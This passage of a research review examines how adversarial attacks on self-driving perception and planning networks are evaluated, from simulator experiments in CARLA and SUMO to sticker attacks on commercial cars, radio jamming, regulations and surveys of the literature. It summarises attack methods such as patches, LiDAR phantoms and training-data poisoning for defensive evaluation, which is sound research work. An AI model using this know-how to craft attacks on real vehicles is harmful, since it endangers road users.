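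Chance can also produce trends. In *AD²*, Sahu, Hazra and colleagues (2026) tested each manipulation at three frequencies, with one run per setting. If frequency had no effect, three different scores would have a one in six chance of falling with each increase in frequency. Six manipulations and two agents give 12 groups of three scores, so about two should show this trend by chance. Three did: blur for both agents, and the stronger ghost objects for Transfuser. The trend alone is therefore weak evidence that more frequent manipulation does more harm. The damage from constant blur is more convincing because it was so large.

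Using one route makes the problem worse. If a bus often blocks the view of a certain traffic light, the same difficulty affects every setting, and small differences in timing decide which runs go wrong. A sensible approach is to treat the first set of runs as a search, pick the few settings that look most harmful, and test them again with new seeds and routes. The experimenter then estimates the effect from the new runs alone.

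### Showing that a failure can happen and estimating how often

A single valid run can prove that a vehicle can fail under an attack. The run is valid only if the manipulation reached the agent as intended and the failure was not a simulator error. Amini and colleagues watched videos of 40 flaky tests and rejected only one as physically impossible, because the streets disappeared and the vehicle no longer stood on the ground. The other variations, such as hitting a vehicle in some runs but not in others, could be real weaknesses of the driving program.

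One attacked run is not enough to show that the attack caused a failure, because agents such as LBC also fail without an attack. Paired runs with and without the attack help, as do logs of the network's outputs for the clean and altered images.

As with faults, a search for failures can't show how often they happen. Amini and colleagues tested whether Pylot kept its distance from other vehicles. Nineteen tests failed when each was run once, and 66 failed when each was run ten times and only the worst result was kept. The increase came from giving each test more chances to fail. A test that fails in 10% of runs, for example, has a 65% chance of failing at least once in ten runs. Keeping the worst result therefore finds more weaknesses but overstates how often the vehicle fails.

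To estimate how often failures occur, the experimenter has to sample routes, weather and traffic seeds at random. The experimenter also has to report a confidence interval when no failures occur. If an attack causes no failures in ten runs, the exact 95% interval for its success rate still extends from 0% to 31%.

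## Checking whether a simulated result holds for real vehicles

To find out whether a simulated result holds for a real vehicle, the experimenter has to compare the simulation with physical measurements. Repeated CARLA runs show how reliably an attack works in the simulator, but they can all contain the same error. For example, if the simulator displays a patch more brightly than a printer could reproduce it, that error is present in every run.

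### Four gaps between simulation and the road

Rendered images differ from photographs in light, colour and detail. An attack looks stronger than it is if the simulated patch keeps colours that paper would lose, as when Wong and colleagues switched off realistic lighting for their patches. On a real road, glare lowers a pattern's contrast by adding the same amount of light to its dark and bright parts. If the dark parts of a printed pattern reflect 5 units and the bright parts 80, 20 units of glare reduce the contrast from 16 to 1 to 4 to 1. An attack can also look weaker than it is, for example if the attacker optimised the pattern on photographs and the renderer changes its colours.

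The sensor's electronics change the data before the network receives it. An experimenter who adds false LiDAR points in memory skips the sensor's timing and filters, which makes the attack look stronger. Leaving out the electronics can also make an attack look weaker. When someone shines a lamp into a real camera, the automatic exposure may darken the whole picture, including a traffic light far from the lamp. Painting a white spot on the image leaves that traffic light clearly visible.

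Vehicle and traffic behaviour can also shift a result in either direction. If real brakes take 0.3 seconds to respond and simulated brakes respond at once, a real vehicle moving at 10 metres per second travels 3 metres farther before it slows down. An attack that causes a near miss in the simulator could then cause a collision on the road. A slow steering motor can make an attack less effective on the road than in the simulator, because it may hardly react to a false command that lasts a tenth of a second. Real drivers behind the vehicle might have collisions that SUMO's safe-speed check prevents in simulation.

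Research agents also differ from production systems, and some drive badly without any attack. Li, Sifakis and colleagues (2024), in *Rigorous Simulation-based Testing for Autonomous Driving Systems*, tested Apollo, Autoware and the built-in autopilots of the simulators CARLA and LGSVL in critical traffic situations. They chose starting positions and speeds from which a safe manoeuvre was possible, and still found major defects, including accidents and traffic violations. A manipulation that delays such an autopilot by a second may bring it into one of these situations and cause a crash that a better controller would have avoided, which makes the attack look stronger than it is. But production systems may also have weaknesses that research agents lack, and only tests on real products can reveal these.

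### Traffic-sign attacks on four commercial cars

Wang, Xie and colleagues (2024), in *Revisiting Physical-World Adversarial Attack on Traffic Sign Recognition*, tested four car models from 2023 and 2024. They drove each car past stop signs or 25 mph speed-limit signs, depending on which signs it could recognise. Stickers on the signs carried patterns from three published attacks, RP₂, SIB and FTE, each optimised on two public detectors, YOLOv5 and Faster R-CNN. They counted an attack as successful if the car failed to display the sign when the driver needed it, and they tested each of the 30 combinations three times.

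| Car | Sign | Attacks that worked, of 6 | Car remembers a sign that disappears? |
|---|---|---|---|
| C1 | stop | 0 | no |
| C2 | stop | 2 | yes |
| C2 | speed limit | 0 | yes |
| C3 | speed limit | 0 | yes |
| C4 | speed limit | 0 | yes |

Only two combinations (6.7%) worked, whereas the papers that introduced the attacks had reported an average success rate of 51.6% when patterns were transferred between academic models. Both successful attacks, however, worked in all three runs. One was RP₂, which had transferred in only 18.9% of cases in its original paper. A commercial system can therefore be more vulnerable to a particular pattern than academic models are.

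Wang and colleagues suggest that the cars' memory for signs is a major reason for the low success rate. They showed a sign to a stationary car for one to three seconds, hid it for up to a minute, and then drove past the place where it had been. Three of the four cars still displayed the sign. To hide a sign from such a car, an attack has to work every time the car could detect it. If the car has ten independent chances to detect the sign and the attack has a 90% probability of success at each, the sign stays hidden throughout only 35% of the time. An attack that uses a fake sign has to succeed only once, so a 10% chance at each of ten independent moments gives it a 65% chance overall.

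Memory alone cannot explain the results, because the car without it also resisted all six attacks, and both successful attacks were on a car with memory. Differences between the cars' detectors probably matter too.

The test conditions may also have favoured the cars. For safety, Wang and colleagues drove at 5 miles per hour, so the last 50 metres before the sign took about 22 seconds. At 25 miles per hour they would take less than 5, giving the car far fewer camera frames in which to detect the sign. The attack failed in all three runs, but that is compatible with a true success rate of up to 71%. The experiment measured only what the car displayed, so it does not show whether a car would have braked.

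Earlier claims about commercial cars were based on fewer car models. *Fooling a Real Car with Adversarial Traffic Signs* (2019) reported that altered signs consistently fooled one commercial system in real driving conditions. FTE had also worked on one unidentified car in its original paper, but it failed on all four cars in this experiment. An attack's success on one car is therefore poor evidence that it will work on another. The experiment also does not show how well CARLA predicts such results, because the patterns came from public detectors rather than a simulator.

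### A validation sequence

To test a simulator's predictions, the experimenter needs the same driving agent, the same manipulation and the same stretch of road in both settings. Yahia and colleagues used different driving programs for their mirror attack in CARLA and on the real car, so if the two vehicles had reacted differently, either the simulator or the driving program could have been the cause. The following sequence separates the possible causes:

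1. **Compare clean sensor data.** Record a drive on a test track, rebuild the track in the simulator and place the simulated sensors at the same positions. Compare the images' brightness, sharpness and noise, and the number of LiDAR points on each object.
2. **Compare the model's errors.** Give the network both sets of data and compare its outputs at each position.
3. **Reproduce one attack on the track.** Include runs without a patch and with a random patch, and measure the colours of the printed pattern under the actual light.
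4. **Compare the vehicles' trajectories.** Match the runs by position on the road, because two vehicles at different speeds reach the same place at different times.

The second step matters because images that look alike to a person can affect a network differently. Its size can be expressed as

G = average of ‖M(x_sim) − M(x_real)‖,

where M is the network and x_sim and x_real are the simulated and real images from the same position. If G is 0.4 metres for the predicted waypoints and the simulated patch moves them by 0.3 metres, the error from rendering is larger than the effect under study. Averages can hide such errors. A detector might miss 10% of signs in both settings, but only distant signs in the simulator and only nearby ones on the track.

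In the last step, the experimenter should compare how much the attack changes the result in the simulator and on the track, because the golden runs may already differ. Suppose the vehicle's greatest distance from the lane centre rises from 0.1 metres in the golden run to 0.9 metres under attack in the simulator, and from 0.3 to 0.6 metres on the track. The attack adds 0.8 metres in simulation but only 0.3 on the track, so the simulated effect is half a metre too large.

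An experimenter who physically reproduces only the most successful attack learns little about false alarms or missed attacks. Euro NCAP, which publishes safety ratings for new cars, offers a useful example in its *Supporting Protocol Safe Driving Crash Avoidance Virtual Testing* (2025). The manufacturer first compares its simulation with physical tests, then submits predictions for a grid of test cases. Euro NCAP picks some of these cases at random and tests them physically.

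An attack study could compare the simulator's predictions with physical tests at different speeds, patch positions and light conditions, as long as the experimenters write down the predictions beforehand. The number of physical tests also matters, because a simulator that predicts the right outcome only 70% of the time still has a 17% chance of being right in all of five randomly chosen cases.

### Adding real computers and real vehicles

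Between a pure simulation and a track test, experimenters can replace simulated parts with real ones step by step.

| Test | Real parts | Simulated parts | What it can reveal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Software-in-the-loop | driving software | computer, sensors, vehicle and street | errors in the software's logic |
| Hardware-in-the-loop | software and onboard computer | sensors, vehicle and street | slow computing or wrongly timed data |
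| Vehicle-in-the-loop | software, computer and vehicle | other traffic, and often the sensor data | braking and steering delays |
| Track test | the whole vehicle and the manipulation | usually nothing | whether the attack works through the real sensors |

In a hardware-in-the-loop test, the onboard computer runs in real time and cannot pause while an attack is computed. A vehicle-in-the-loop test adds the real vehicle's movements. But if the simulator still supplies the camera images, the test cannot show whether a printed patch would work.

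Connecting real and simulated parts can also introduce errors. *On the evaluation of the impact of jamming attacks* (Malik, 2026) describes a software-in-the-loop test of a remote-driving system. The software was designed to brake when messages were delayed by more than 150 milliseconds, and to stop the vehicle and disconnect after 1,500 milliseconds without a message. In 1,680 runs with delayed messages, the vehicle braked safely in about 31% and disconnected in 45%. In some runs, the software reacted slightly earlier or later than expected. The control software ran in real time, while the network simulator ran at its own pace, so Malik had to match the two clocks. Otherwise, an experimenter might mistake a timing error in the test equipment for a weakness in the vehicle.

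*MetAdv* (Liu, Li and colleagues, 2025) presents a platform for all three kinds of in-the-loop test. It is based on CARLA 0.9.15 and has three layers. The top layer lets the experimenter choose the attack and the driving system, the middle layer runs the simulation, and the bottom layer sends the resulting control commands to physical hardware.

The platform includes 23 digital attacks, such as FGSM and PGD, and 10 that put a pattern on an object. It supports Apollo, openpilot, two small laboratory vehicles and commercial cars from Tesla, Xiaomi, XPeng and Luxeed. In the pattern attacks, one renderer draws the altered object and CARLA draws the background, so the experimenter has to check that the light and shadow match. A mismatch could make the object stand out.

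*MetAdv* can also record a driver's brain activity, eye movements and takeovers. Liu and colleagues propose measuring the system's robustness by comparing how often drivers take over. The comparison works only if drivers do not know which runs contain an attack, because a driver who expects one may take over sooner.

The three-page paper describes what the platform can do but gives no attack success rates and no comparison of simulated and physical runs. The platform provides tools for the validation sequence, but the paper gives no evidence that attacks effective in CARLA also work on the supported cars.

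### Jamming in simulation and in a radio chamber

Experiments with false or missing radio messages need a different check, because their results depend on how the simulator models radio waves. Malik's thesis at Chalmers University of Technology includes both the ComFASE platoon simulations and a physical jamming experiment. For the experiment, Malik and colleagues jammed a Wi-Fi video link in a chamber that keeps out other radio signals. The link represented the video feed from a drone to an automated forestry shuttle, which shows the shuttle hazards beyond the range of its own sensors.

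UDP sends each piece of data once, while SRT can resend lost pieces and encrypt them. In a comparison of the two for sending the video, SRT delivered more undistorted frames but also lost more frames permanently, especially with encryption. UDP kept the better picture quality under jamming.

These results cannot confirm the platoon simulations, because the chamber experiment used ordinary Wi-Fi and measured picture quality. The simulated vehicles exchanged short messages over IEEE 802.11p, a radio standard for vehicles, and the outcome was hard braking or a collision. Malik leaves comparing simulated and real jamming to future work and warns against treating the simulated values as precise thresholds for real attacks.

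In simulation, an attack that weakens the legitimate radio signal caused collisions in 26% of runs when it targeted the last of four vehicles, but in 7% when it targeted the second. Malik attributes the difference mainly to the last vehicle's distance from the leader. The simulation modeled radio waves as traveling through empty space, where the received power falls with the square of the distance, so a vehicle three times as far away receives a ninth of the power. On a road, the vehicles in between may block part of the signal and the road surface may reflect it, so the real difference could be larger or smaller.

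A direct check would put two 802.11p radios in the chamber and measure how many messages they lose at different values of

SINR = S/(I + N),

where S is the power of the wanted signal, I that of interfering signals and N that of noise. The experimenter could then compare the losses with the simulator's at the same SINR and repeat the platoon runs with the measured values. This would test the radio model without putting any vehicle at risk.

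### Simulators built from recorded drives

Some newer simulators reconstruct a street from the camera images and LiDAR scans of a real drive. One common method, Gaussian splatting, represents the scene as many coloured, partly transparent blobs. An optimisation algorithm adjusts their positions, shapes and colours until the rendered views match the recorded images. The simulator can then render the street from new positions. This can considerably narrow the gap in appearance between simulated and real images, because the colours and textures come from a real street.

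The reconstruction is most reliable near the recorded path. If a steering attack pushes the vehicle 3 metres sideways, its camera may face the side of a parked van that the original drive never recorded, so the rendered van may be blurred or distorted. These flaws may cause further errors by the network, which would make the attack look stronger than it is. A stopping attack is easier to test in such a simulator because the vehicle slows down but stays on the recorded path.

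A patch added to a basic reconstruction may have the wrong lighting. The reconstruction stores colours as they appeared in the recording, including that day's light and shadows. It does not calculate how sunlight would fall on a new object, so a patch placed in the shade of a building may look too bright. Altering the finished camera image instead avoids this problem, but the views still become less reliable if the vehicle leaves the recorded path.

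Recorded traffic may not react to the attacked vehicle. If that vehicle brakes, a following car that repeats its recorded movement will drive into it or through it. The experimenter has to replace such cars with simulated ones that respond.

The experimenter can check the reconstruction by recording a second drive in the next lane and leaving it out of the optimisation. Comparing the network's outputs for these real images with its outputs for views rendered from the same positions shows how far the vehicle can stray from the first drive's path before the results become unreliable. A third drive past a printed patch would allow the same check of the pasted patch.

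### What regulators ask of virtual tests

Manufacturers that use simulation to get a vehicle approved have to show that the simulation is credible. In the EU, *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2022/1426* (2022) sets out the approval procedure for fully automated vehicles. Part 4 of its Annex III deals with the "virtual toolchain", which is the simulator and the models and programs used with it. The assessment covers what the simulation can do, how accurately it reproduces measured data, whether its code is sound, whether its users are competent and whether it suits the purpose.

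Attack experiments especially need a simulator suited to the purpose. A simulator may predict braking distances to within a few centimetres and still be unsuitable for testing patches if nobody has compared its colours with photographs. The EU has since amended Annex III, according to EUR-Lex, its online collection of laws, so manufacturers need to consult the current version.

The UN's vehicle regulation forum adopted the first global rules for fully automated driving in June 2026. WAM's *New global rules clear road for driverless vehicles* (2026) reports that manufacturers must provide evidence from simulation, track tests and real-world trials, and that virtual testing tools must meet strict credibility criteria. The rules exist in two identical versions because the forum's members belong to different international agreements. One is UN Regulation 185, which covers cars, buses and lorries,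 among other vehicles, according to GlobalAutoRegs, a website that tracks vehicle regulations.

Reports differ on when the rules take effect. WAM expected them to enter into force about a month after their adoption, but an official quoted in The Korea Herald's *First global rules adopted for self-driving cars* expected January 2027. The rules do not cover systems that only assist a driver. Those have separate UN rules, published on EUR-Lex, with their own annex on the credibility of virtual toolchains.

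Neither news report mentions a required test with adversarial patches or altered sensor data. Such reports omit most technical details, so this is only weak evidence that the regulation contains no such test. A fixed test is less likely, however, because the rules rely on "safety assurance" rather than explicitly stated performance metrics, according to Sidley's *A New Global Milestone for Autonomous Vehicles* (2026), a law firm's summary of the draft. A manufacturer has to show that its system poses no unreasonable risk, and it could do so partly by testing learned components under attack.

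UN Regulation 155 requires manufacturers to assess cybersecurity risks and test their security measures. Whether a manufacturer tests a camera network with adversarial patches therefore depends largely on whether its risk assessment includes them. Under guidance listed by GlobalAutoRegs, an authority must share cybersecurity information at least 14 days before granting a first approval, and other countries' authorities have 14 days to comment, which gives them some opportunity to object to a gap.

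The UN is still working on learned components and virtual tests. A reference document on AI is due in June 2027, and GlobalAutoRegs lists credibility levels, uncertainties and safety margins among the unresolved questions about replacing physical tests with virtual ones. If a simulated vehicle stops 2 metres before a pedestrian but the simulator's stopping distances can be off by 3 metres, the authority needs an agreed safety margin to decide whether the vehicle has passed.

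## How much evidence there is on learned components

Researchers have attacked many learned components in isolation, but few while the components were driving a vehicle. Literature reviews have tried to count both kinds of study, but the counts depend heavily on which papers each review included.

### A taxonomy of 21 papers

For their taxonomy of system-level attacks, Jamshidiyan Tehrani and colleagues searched three databases for papers from January 2017 to January 2024 that mentioned autonomy, vehicles and attacks. They then narrowed the results in stages:

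| Stage | Papers left |
|---|---|
| Search the databases | 9,748 |
| Remove duplicates and unsuitable journals and conferences | 1,125 |
| Read the titles | 83 |
| Read the abstracts | 30 |
| Add related papers that cite these or that these cite | 50 |
| Read the full papers | 21 |

A paper qualified only if it tested an attack on a learned component and reported how the vehicle then failed. This ruled out papers where the attack only blinded a sensor and papers where altered signs were filmed from a manually driven car.

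Thirteen of the 21 papers attacked perception, seven attacked end-to-end models and one attacked planning. None attacked a learned component for localisation or control. Five papers used CARLA and one used SUMO. In the SUMO study, the attacker poisoned the training data of a learned controller meant to reduce congestion. When the attacker's car later reached a certain speed and position, the vehicle it controlled accelerated or slowed down wrongly and hit the car in front.

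The papers describe three common chains of failure. A wrong steering prediction makes the vehicle leave its path and sometimes hit a wall or another object. A missed object or a false detection leads to a collision or sudden braking. A misread traffic light makes the vehicle run a red light or stop for no reason. In 16 papers the attacker aimed for a particular failure, such as a lane departure, and in the other five the attacker aimed for any failure.

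Most attacks in the taxonomy by Jamshidiyan Tehrani and colleagues target object detection and tracking, but this count does not support their conclusion that detection and tracking are the most vulnerable part of the vehicle. Researchers may choose object detectors because published attacks on them are easy to reuse, and nobody knows how a planner would have performed under the same number of attacks. The taxonomy also excludes papers that report no failure of the vehicle, so it cannot show how often attacks fail.

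### The share of tests on complete systems

Three reviews share the title *SoK*, short for "systematisation of knowledge". The 2022 *SoK* covers 53 papers, mainly from 2017 to 2021, and lists 63 attacks and defences. Only 16 of these (25.4%) were tested for their effect on how a complete system drove, in simulation or on the road. For camera object detection, the most studied component, the share was 7.4%. Such tests were normal in related fields, where the review reports a share of 100% for attacks on drones and 94% for attacks on speech and speaker recognition.

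The missing tests matter because later steps can correct a component's errors. The 2022 *SoK* cites an estimate that an attack on an object detector can succeed up to 98% of the time and still not affect the vehicle's object tracking.

These figures describe the field as it was more than four years ago. The 2025 *SoK* covers more papers, 121 from 2015 to 2025, but it has a different purpose and deals with sensor attacks on cars, ground robots and drones. For each attack, two experts drew a graph of how the error could pass from the sensor to the vehicle's movement, and under what conditions. One graph suggests that creating a LiDAR phantom directly in front of a car is difficult with current equipment. A moving phantom farther away is more feasible, and the car may still brake hard if its prediction module predicts that the phantom will cross the car's path.

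The 2025 review excludes end-to-end driving and foundation models, which it calls unusual architectures. It therefore does not cover agents such as TCP and UniAD, so its larger number of papers does not show that the evidence on them has grown.

The 2026 *SoK* examines 48 peer-reviewed studies of attacks on perception, published from 2019 to 2025. Most of the studies cover attacks on a single type of sensor, and the *SoK* lists limited real-world testing as one of the main gaps. Its own example, an attack that combines an infrared laser with false LiDAR points, was also only simulated.

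### What the closed-loop studies cover

The table compares 12 closed-loop experiments on learned components in CARLA and SUMO. Years in brackets are those of the agents.

| Study | Agent or learned component | Input | Simulator | Routes and repetitions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Boloor and colleagues, 2019 | imitation and reinforcement-learning networks | camera | CARLA 0.8.2 | turns, junctions and straight roads in two towns; 600 optimised runs |
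| Piazzesi and colleagues, 2022 | LBC (2020) | camera | CARLA | 4 routes; 30 runs each per attack |
| Wong and colleagues, 2025 | TCP (2022), NEAT (2021), Rails (2021) | camera | CARLA 0.9.10 | 2 locations; 3 trials of the stopping patch on TCP |
| *Cyberattack Resilience of Autonomous Vehicle Sensor Systems*, 2025 | a version of NEAT | colour and depth cameras | CARLA | more than 160 episodes in total |
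| *AD²*, 2026 | Transfuser (2023), InterFuser (2023) | camera and LiDAR | CARLA 0.9.10.1 | 1 route; 1 run per setting |
| Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2024 | UniAD, VAD | cameras | CARLA 0.9.15 | routes from Bench2Drive |
| *Dynamic Deception*, 2026 | SimLingo | camera | CARLA | pedestrians beside the vehicle; 10 runs per condition |
| Zhang, Zhang and Mao, 2026 | collaborative perception network | shared LiDAR features | CARLA 0.9.16 | 22 attacked runs in total |
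| Zhao and colleagues, 2026 | Supercombo, the network in openpilot | camera | CARLA 0.9.11 | 4 traffic scenarios; 20 runs per fault type |
| Yuan and Kurdahi, 2026 | learned perception and planning | camera | CARLA | 3 manoeuvres; about 240 runs per fault rate |
| Fan and colleagues, 2024 | left-turn policies | positions and speeds | SUMO | left turns across oncoming traffic |
| Saleh and colleagues, 2026 | traffic-signal network | V2X reports | SUMO | 1 junction; 8 traffic seeds |

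The table includes six of the nine open-source Leaderboard agents, all but LAV, IA and CILRS. Only NEAT appears in two rows, once with patches in the street and once with altered sensor data, so neither experiment repeats the other. Many of the CARLA experiments used four or fewer routes or traffic scenarios. None of the listed versions is CARLA 1.0.

An experiment is easier to check if its code is public. The 2022 *SoK* lists the code by Boloor and colleagues as open. Wong and colleagues attacked open-source agents, but their paper does not announce a release of the attack code.

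### Why the coverage is thin

Manufacturers keep their networks confidential, but most attacks in the taxonomy need the network's parameters. Testing a real vehicle is also expensive. The 2022 *SoK* cites a price of $250,000 per vehicle, and a laboratory also needs a test track and safety measures. Academic researchers therefore mostly attack research agents or open-source software.

Connecting these agents to an attack also takes a lot of work. According to the 2022 review, this is a likely reason why so few studies test a complete system, since researchers have to change how the simulator renders the street or produces sensor data. The PCLA framework has made part of this work easier since 2025. But the CARLA Leaderboard moved to another platform that year and earlier agents' results disappeared from it, which makes it harder to choose agents by their past performance.

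Judging by the size of the experiments, computing time probably also limits the number of routes. Testing the nine Leaderboard agents on 30 routes, with ten runs each for no patch, a random patch and an optimised patch, would take 8,100 runs. At five minutes per run, that is 675 hours, or about four weeks on one computer. The tests would also require optimising up to 270 patches, one for each agent and route. Wong and colleagues think a standard patch size is unlikely to work for all agents, because the agents differ in the number and resolution of their cameras.

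Agents also tie researchers to old simulator versions, because moving an agent to a new version changes the images its network receives, and the team may have to retrain it. Wong and colleagues point out that several earlier attacks, including the painted lines by Boloor and colleagues, used a model developed for CARLA 0.8. The problem seems to continue, since the table shows that *AD²* still used version 0.9.10.1 in 2026.

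Even studies of similar agents are hard to combine. The 2022 *SoK* argues that results are comparable only if the driving scenario and the measure are the same. In the table, Piazzesi and colleagues count completed runs, *AD²* reports driving scores, and Zhang, Zhang and Mao count unnecessary or late braking, so an average of these results would have no clear meaning.

Judging by the table, few teams repeat each other's experiments, and missing code is a plausible reason. Of the 34 papers from security conferences in the 2022 review, only seven had public code. For attacks on sensors it was one in 12, partly because these attacks often need custom hardware. More than half of the papers from computer vision and machine learning conferences had public code. The review suggests that teams who cannot share their hardware could at least publish a software model of its effects, such as how many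 false points their laser can add to a LiDAR scan. Other teams could then reproduce the attack in a simulator.

### What the existing evidence supports

One could object that more experiments are unnecessary because the vulnerability is already well established. Dozens of studies have misled learned components, and several closed-loop experiments have ended in collisions. Two papers in the taxonomy tested production cars. In one, marks painted on the road made a Tesla Model S follow a false lane line towards oncoming traffic. In the other, cars with driver assistance reacted to projected images of people and traffic signs as if they were real.

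An attack on a learned component can make a complete vehicle drive dangerously, so developers have good reason to work on defences now. The existing studies also help find weaknesses in the particular agents they test.

Claims about how common or serious the problem is need a broader sample. The taxonomy contains roughly equal numbers of attacks on vehicles with one type of sensor and vehicles that combine several. This shows that combining sensors does not make a vehicle immune, but it does not show that both designs are equally easy to attack. To compare them, researchers would have to run the same attacks on several agents of each design over the same routes, and report the failed attacks too.

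The same applies to any claim that newer agents are safer than older ones, because the studies in the table also differ in their attacks, routes and measures. Claims about production cars need tests on those cars as well.

Jamshidiyan Tehrani and colleagues found a lack of research on why some attacks mislead a model without causing the vehicle to fail. The test with TCP's GPS rules switched off is one example of such research.

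### A public leaderboard for attacks and defences

Wong and colleagues propose a public leaderboard where some teams submit attacks and others driving agents, all tested in the same simulated environments. It would extend the CARLA Leaderboard, whose standard interface already lets different agents drive the same routes. Attackers could try to defeat the most robust agents, and developers could improve their agents against the strongest attacks.

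Parts of this idea have precedents. The CARLA RAI Leaderboard compares agents by their bias and environmental impact. The 2022 *SoK* introduced PASS, a platform with common driving scenarios, measures and interfaces for attacks and defences. Its developers planned to make it open source and to run tests for groups without the necessary hardware. In a first demonstration, they tested attacks on stop signs under 45 combinations of speed, weather and lighting. Results for the detector and for the whole vehicle often contradicted each other.

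PASS uses a modular driving system in which researchers can replace individual components. The proposed leaderboard would instead test complete agents as their developers submitted them, including their rules and controllers. It was still a proposal in 2025, and it is unclear whether anyone has built it since.

A leaderboard would solve the problem of differing routes and measures. If the routes were public, though, an attacker could optimise a patch for one wall in one town, and a developer could train an agent to ignore that patch. Hidden routes would make both harder. The organisers would also have to publish unsuccessful attacks, because a list of only the best attacks would again leave out how often attacks fail.
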